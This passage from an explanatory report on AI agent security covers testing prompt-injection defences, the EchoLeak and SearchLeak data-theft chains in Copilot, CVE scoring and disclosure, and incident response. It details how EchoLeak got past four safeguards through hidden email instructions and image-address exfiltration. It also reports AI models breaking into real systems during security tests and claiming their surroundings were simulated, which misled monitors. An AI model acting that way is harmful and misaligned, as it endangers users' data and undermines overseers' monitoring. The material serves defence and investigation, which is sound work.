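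Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in real sessions, using a model as the judge. The judge found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. All of these sessions had already been flagged for review, and users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users may explain part of the gap. A controlled experiment in the same announcement is more convincing. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused a dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. This is good evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous commands than a tired human reviewer does, but it doesn't show that auto mode can resist a determined attacker.

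Test results also go out of date, because a provider can change a model or its safeguards on its own servers without changing the name that customers see. Anthropic reports the exact versions of Claude Code and Codex that Trajectory Labs tested, which is good practice, and notes that OpenAI had since updated its reviewer. But one of auto mode's safeguards, the probe that scans incoming text for injections, runs on Anthropic's side, so the version of Claude Code on a user's computer may not show which version of the probe is running. Anthropic also changed auto mode's rules in early September, days after Rehberger published. Because of these changes, which Anthropic announced in release notes, neither the 0 in 720 nor the 10 in 15 describes the current product exactly.

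A third fault is to report an agent's security without its usefulness. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. He and colleagues found that imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks made Llama safer but cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2% to 15.5%.

Testing a defence only on clean tasks can miss how much it reduces an agent's usefulness during an attack. PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious text, left Qwen's performance on clean tasks roughly unchanged, at 63.9% compared with 61.9% without it. But when the text contained an injection, Qwen completed only 25.5% of its users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 44.5% without any defence. The detector had discarded information the agent needed along with the attack. Someone who only wants to disrupt a service could exploit this by adding suspicious text to documents the agent has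 to read.

### How to judge a claimed defence

Suppose a vendor offers the support company a mail filter that stopped all 300 injections in the vendor's tests. The company could check the claim as follows.

1. Write down what the filter is supposed to prevent, such as sending one customer's order records to another, and what the attacker can see and do. A fraudster can send many emails and read the replies.
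2. Find out what enforces the protection. If ordinary code allows order details to go only to the address stored with the order, engineers can review that code and look for ways around it. If the protection depends on a model's judgement, continue with the steps below.
3. Send the same 300 emails to the assistant with the filter off. If only three of them work, the vendor's test shows very little about the filter.
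4. Count the techniques as well as the emails. Zero successes in 300 independent attempts gives an upper bound of about 1%. If the 300 emails are variations on 20 ideas, the bound could be as high as 14%.
5. Let people attack the filter after reading how it works, with automated tools to help them. They should use a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a refund tool that only records payments. Report how long they tried and how many attempts they made, and keep some of their attacks hidden from the vendor for a later test.
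6. Decide success from the records of the refund and mail tools where possible. Read a sample of the remaining cases by hand, including some that the automated judge called failures.
7. Measure the ordinary work, with and without attacks. The test set should include awkward but honest messages, such as one from a customer who forwards a suspicious email and asks whether the company sent it.
8. Record the date and every version number, and repeat the test whenever the vendor or the model's provider changes something. Old attacks are useful for catching a defence that has got worse, but the testers also need to look for new ones.
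9. Estimate the damage if the filter fails anyway. The company could accept a filter that its testers broke in three days if the refund tool can't pay more than $50 and the rule about order records is in code. It should reject the same filter if nothing else stands between a stranger's email and the customer database.

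## Responding to an attack: disclosure, repair and investigation

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software normally reports it privately to the maker. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which dates from 1999, gives the flaw an identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one. Analysts rate its severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The maker writes a patch, checks that the attack no longer works and releases the new version. After an agreed delay the details become public, and customers check their version number to see whether they are safe.

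Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* that adapting this cycle to AI security is "doomed to fail", largely because AI flaws are hard to locate and may have no fix. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, is a useful test of that claim because everyone involved followed the cycle closely.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and putting them into a language model's prompt. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email. The attack worked when an employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email's text, even if the employee had never opened the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past four safeguards.

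1. A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The email's instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link, with the address on a separate line.
3. The employee would still have had to click on the link. The researchers therefore made Copilot write an image, which a browser loads automatically, and put the stolen data in the image's address.
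4. The browser accepted images only from approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The researchers also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that they repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff questions and leave of absence, so that the email would match many queries. The attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and internal documents. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer.

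Aim reported the flaw in January, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. The record that GCVE (2025) reproduces for CVE-2025-32711 has no version number, because Microsoft hosts the product. Customers did not have to install anything, but they could not check the repair. They also got conflicting advice about their earlier exposure. Ravia wrote that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page notes that companies can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails.

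The repairs that Reddy and Gujral mention are all in the software around the model. Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 according to Ravia, could still mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. Microsoft (2025) calls this an inherent risk of current language models and tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm. It compares this approach to the protections that stop memory errors in ordinary software from turning into break-ins, which is a fair comparison except that programmers also fix the memory errors they find.

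A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar theft from Copilot's search page. The employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot treated instructions in the link as the employee's own request. Copilot put the title of an email into an image address, and the browser requested the image before a safeguard could neutralise it. This time Bing's image search passed the data on. Bing.com was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every flaw researchers report, but it evidently missed this one. A model that never followed instructions in retrieved emails would have stopped EchoLeak but not SearchLeak, where the surrounding software presented the attacker's text as the user's.

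### Scores and identifiers

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5. Both gave it 3.9 for how easy it is to exploit but disagreed about its impact:

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

The factor 1.08 applies when a flaw in one component does harm beyond that component's own authority. Microsoft applied it to EchoLeak, but the NVD did not. It is hard to say where Copilot's authority ends, since it can read whatever its user can. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity. Microsoft's score was higher than the NVD's for EchoLeak but lower for SearchLeak, which Microsoft scored 6.5 and the NVD 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

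CVSS also has no field for an attack's success rate, which may be the most important number for an AI flaw. The same error can also matter more in one product than another. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a vision system that confuses red with green, which is dangerous in a car but hardly matters at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

The categories also fit poorly. EchoLeak's record now puts it in a general class for injection flaws, in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input. The special element in the database attack was a quotation mark, but EchoLeak's email contained only ordinary English. Prompt injection now has its own class, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page listed 29 CVE records under it in November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a Cisco engineer's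 forecast of 70,135 new CVEs of all kinds for the year. The 29 records are an undercount, because some prompt injection flaws, including EchoLeak, are filed under other classes.

People disagree about whether a model should get a CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against it, because an identifier should help users find and fix a particular weakness, and nearly every model is open to jailbreaks and extraction. It compares the model to a database that works as designed while a careless application passes it hostile queries. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record a similar view from the program's AI working group, which was drafting guidance and found that most issues arise in applications.

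This works for EchoLeak, where Microsoft had something to repair. But the database comparison leaves out that a database gives programmers a safe way to pass in hostile text and a language model doesn't. If only applications get identifiers, each developer has to answer for a weakness they can't remove, and the model's maker never has to record it. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights. An identifier would be useful there, since anyone who had downloaded the file could compare checksums. A company that had since fine-tuned the model would need to know which file it started from, because the fine-tuned file's checksum would no longer match.

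### Where to report a flaw

Many AI companies provide no channel for reporting security flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Policies that covered AI usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%) and prompt injection (71%), but seldom of jailbreaks (27%).

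Researchers also want a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. That is about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five. Even a vendor with a good policy may decide that a report describes no flaw, as Anthropic did when it told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed.

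Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it to each company separately. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most asked for the name of the model but not for its exact version or how the reporter accessed it, although developers need both to reproduce a problem. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases. The form saves the reporter work, but each developer still has to find its own fix.

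Researchers usually delay publishing an attack to give the maker time to write a patch. If no remedy exists, it is unclear how long they should wait. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that every developer can use them in the next round of training. Developers would have time to restrict access in the meantime, but attackers could use the batch against any model whose developer was slow to retrain.

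### Checking a repair

A programmer who has added a missing length check can rerun the input that crashed the program, and one run is usually enough to show whether the fix works. Suppose instead that a prompt injection worked on 20% of attempts before an update and fails ten times in a row afterwards. If the update had changed nothing, ten straight failures would still occur with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The tester needs 14 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%, and even then has tested only one wording of the injection.

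Microsoft has said that in several cases of prompt injection in Copilot, "previously reported behaviors could no longer be reproduced". This careful wording may be the most anyone can say about whether a flaw in a model has been fixed.

Training can also undo an earlier repair, because it adjusts weights that many behaviours share. Opus 5.5 resisted injections as well as the previous version did, but it did worse on other malicious instructions. Developers therefore have to repeat old tests on every new version. Changes to the surrounding software are easier to preserve. If Copilot's program blocks outside images, it will still block them after Microsoft replaces the model.

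### Searching millions of transcripts

Investigators of a conventional break-in search logs for traces such as an unfamiliar network address. An AI agent's log, or transcript, contains such traces and the reasons the model wrote down before each step. Anthropic searched such transcripts in July 2026 to find out whether its models had ever broken into real outside systems during security tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents. But Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the files quickly, and the search missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside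 evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude read the flagged transcripts, which would have taken a person about 770 working years at ten minutes each. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring as long as Claude can recognise such cases in the transcripts of other Claude models.

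A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, they missed the most worrying of the three original incidents because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's own staff had made a similar mistake. In July they explained the attacks using the models' stated beliefs, and in September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Plain-language logs are quick to search and easy to understand, but the explanations in them come from the system under investigation. Network addresses and records of tool calls are better evidence of what happened.

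Unlike other investigators, those studying an AI system can restart the model partway through a transcript, change a piece of evidence and see whether it acts differently. With Claude Mythos 5, clearer signs that the targets were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Reruns also showed how much had depended on chance, since one model that had stopped on its own during the real incident carried on in most of them.

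Anthropic searched its training data but found no single root cause and no fault that engineers could patch. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement.

### Recovering from a poisoned model

Suppose investigators conclude that someone has planted a backdoor. The owner has three options, which can be combined.

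| Option | What it requires | What it costs | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain | Training data without the poison | A new training run and new tests | Poison that nobody found |
| Roll back | A copy from before the poisoning | Everything the model has learned since | Weaknesses that later versions had reduced |
| Restrict | Rules in the surrounding software | Some of the model's usefulness | The backdoor |

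Retraining is affordable for the support company, which only has to repeat its fine-tuning. The maker of a large model might have to spend tens of millions of dollars again, after first finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge collection of web text. Bieringer and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove whether the data, reused weights or training code caused the behaviour, so the owner could pay for a new run and get the same backdoor. Training the existing model to answer correctly when the trigger appears is cheaper but, like unlearning, may only suppress the behaviour.

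A rollback takes minutes if the owner has kept the old files, but the owner has to know when the poisoning began. Older models can also be much easier to attack. Judging by Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, going back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would make each injection more than eight times as likely to succeed. Restricting the system is usually the sensible first step, because it works immediately and doesn't depend on knowing the cause.

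### After a fraudulent refund

Suppose the support company discovers that its assistant refunded $50 for a lamp that was never broken, after an email claimed the returns team had approved the refund. The assistant's operator could respond as follows.

1. Switch off automatic refunds and send all requests to an employee. The assistant can go on answering questions about deliveries, unless there are signs that it has also sent out customers' records.
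2. Save the original email with any hidden text, the full prompt, the tool calls, and the versions of the model and filters. The provider may change the model next week, and the operator would then be unable to repeat the attack.
3. Find out whether the note mattered. On a copy of the system whose refund tool only records payments, run the email 50 times as it arrived and 50 times without the note. If the assistant pays 40 times with the note and 3 times without it, the note caused the refund. If it pays about 40 times either way, the customer simply told a convincing lie, and the company needs a better refund policy rather than a better filter.
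4. Look for other cases in the payment records first, by searching for repeated cards, addresses and amounts. Then search the emails for similar claims, in other wordings too. The assistant's own explanations of its refunds are poor evidence.
5. Repair the program around the model. Ordinary code can check the returns team's records before it pays a refund that relies on their approval. Test the change with the original email, reworded versions and honest complaints.
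6. Tell the model's provider, with the exact version and the saved prompt. If records leaked, inform the customers concerned. A CVE would serve little purpose, because nobody else runs this assistant.
7. Remove the fraudulent exchange from the ticket archive. Otherwise the next round of fine-tuning will include it as an example of a correctly approved refund.
8. Turn automatic refunds back on with a lower limit. Microsoft advises giving agents privileges only when they need them and removing them after each use, so the program could grant permission for one refund on one order at a time. Keep the fraudster's email as a test for every future version of the assistant.
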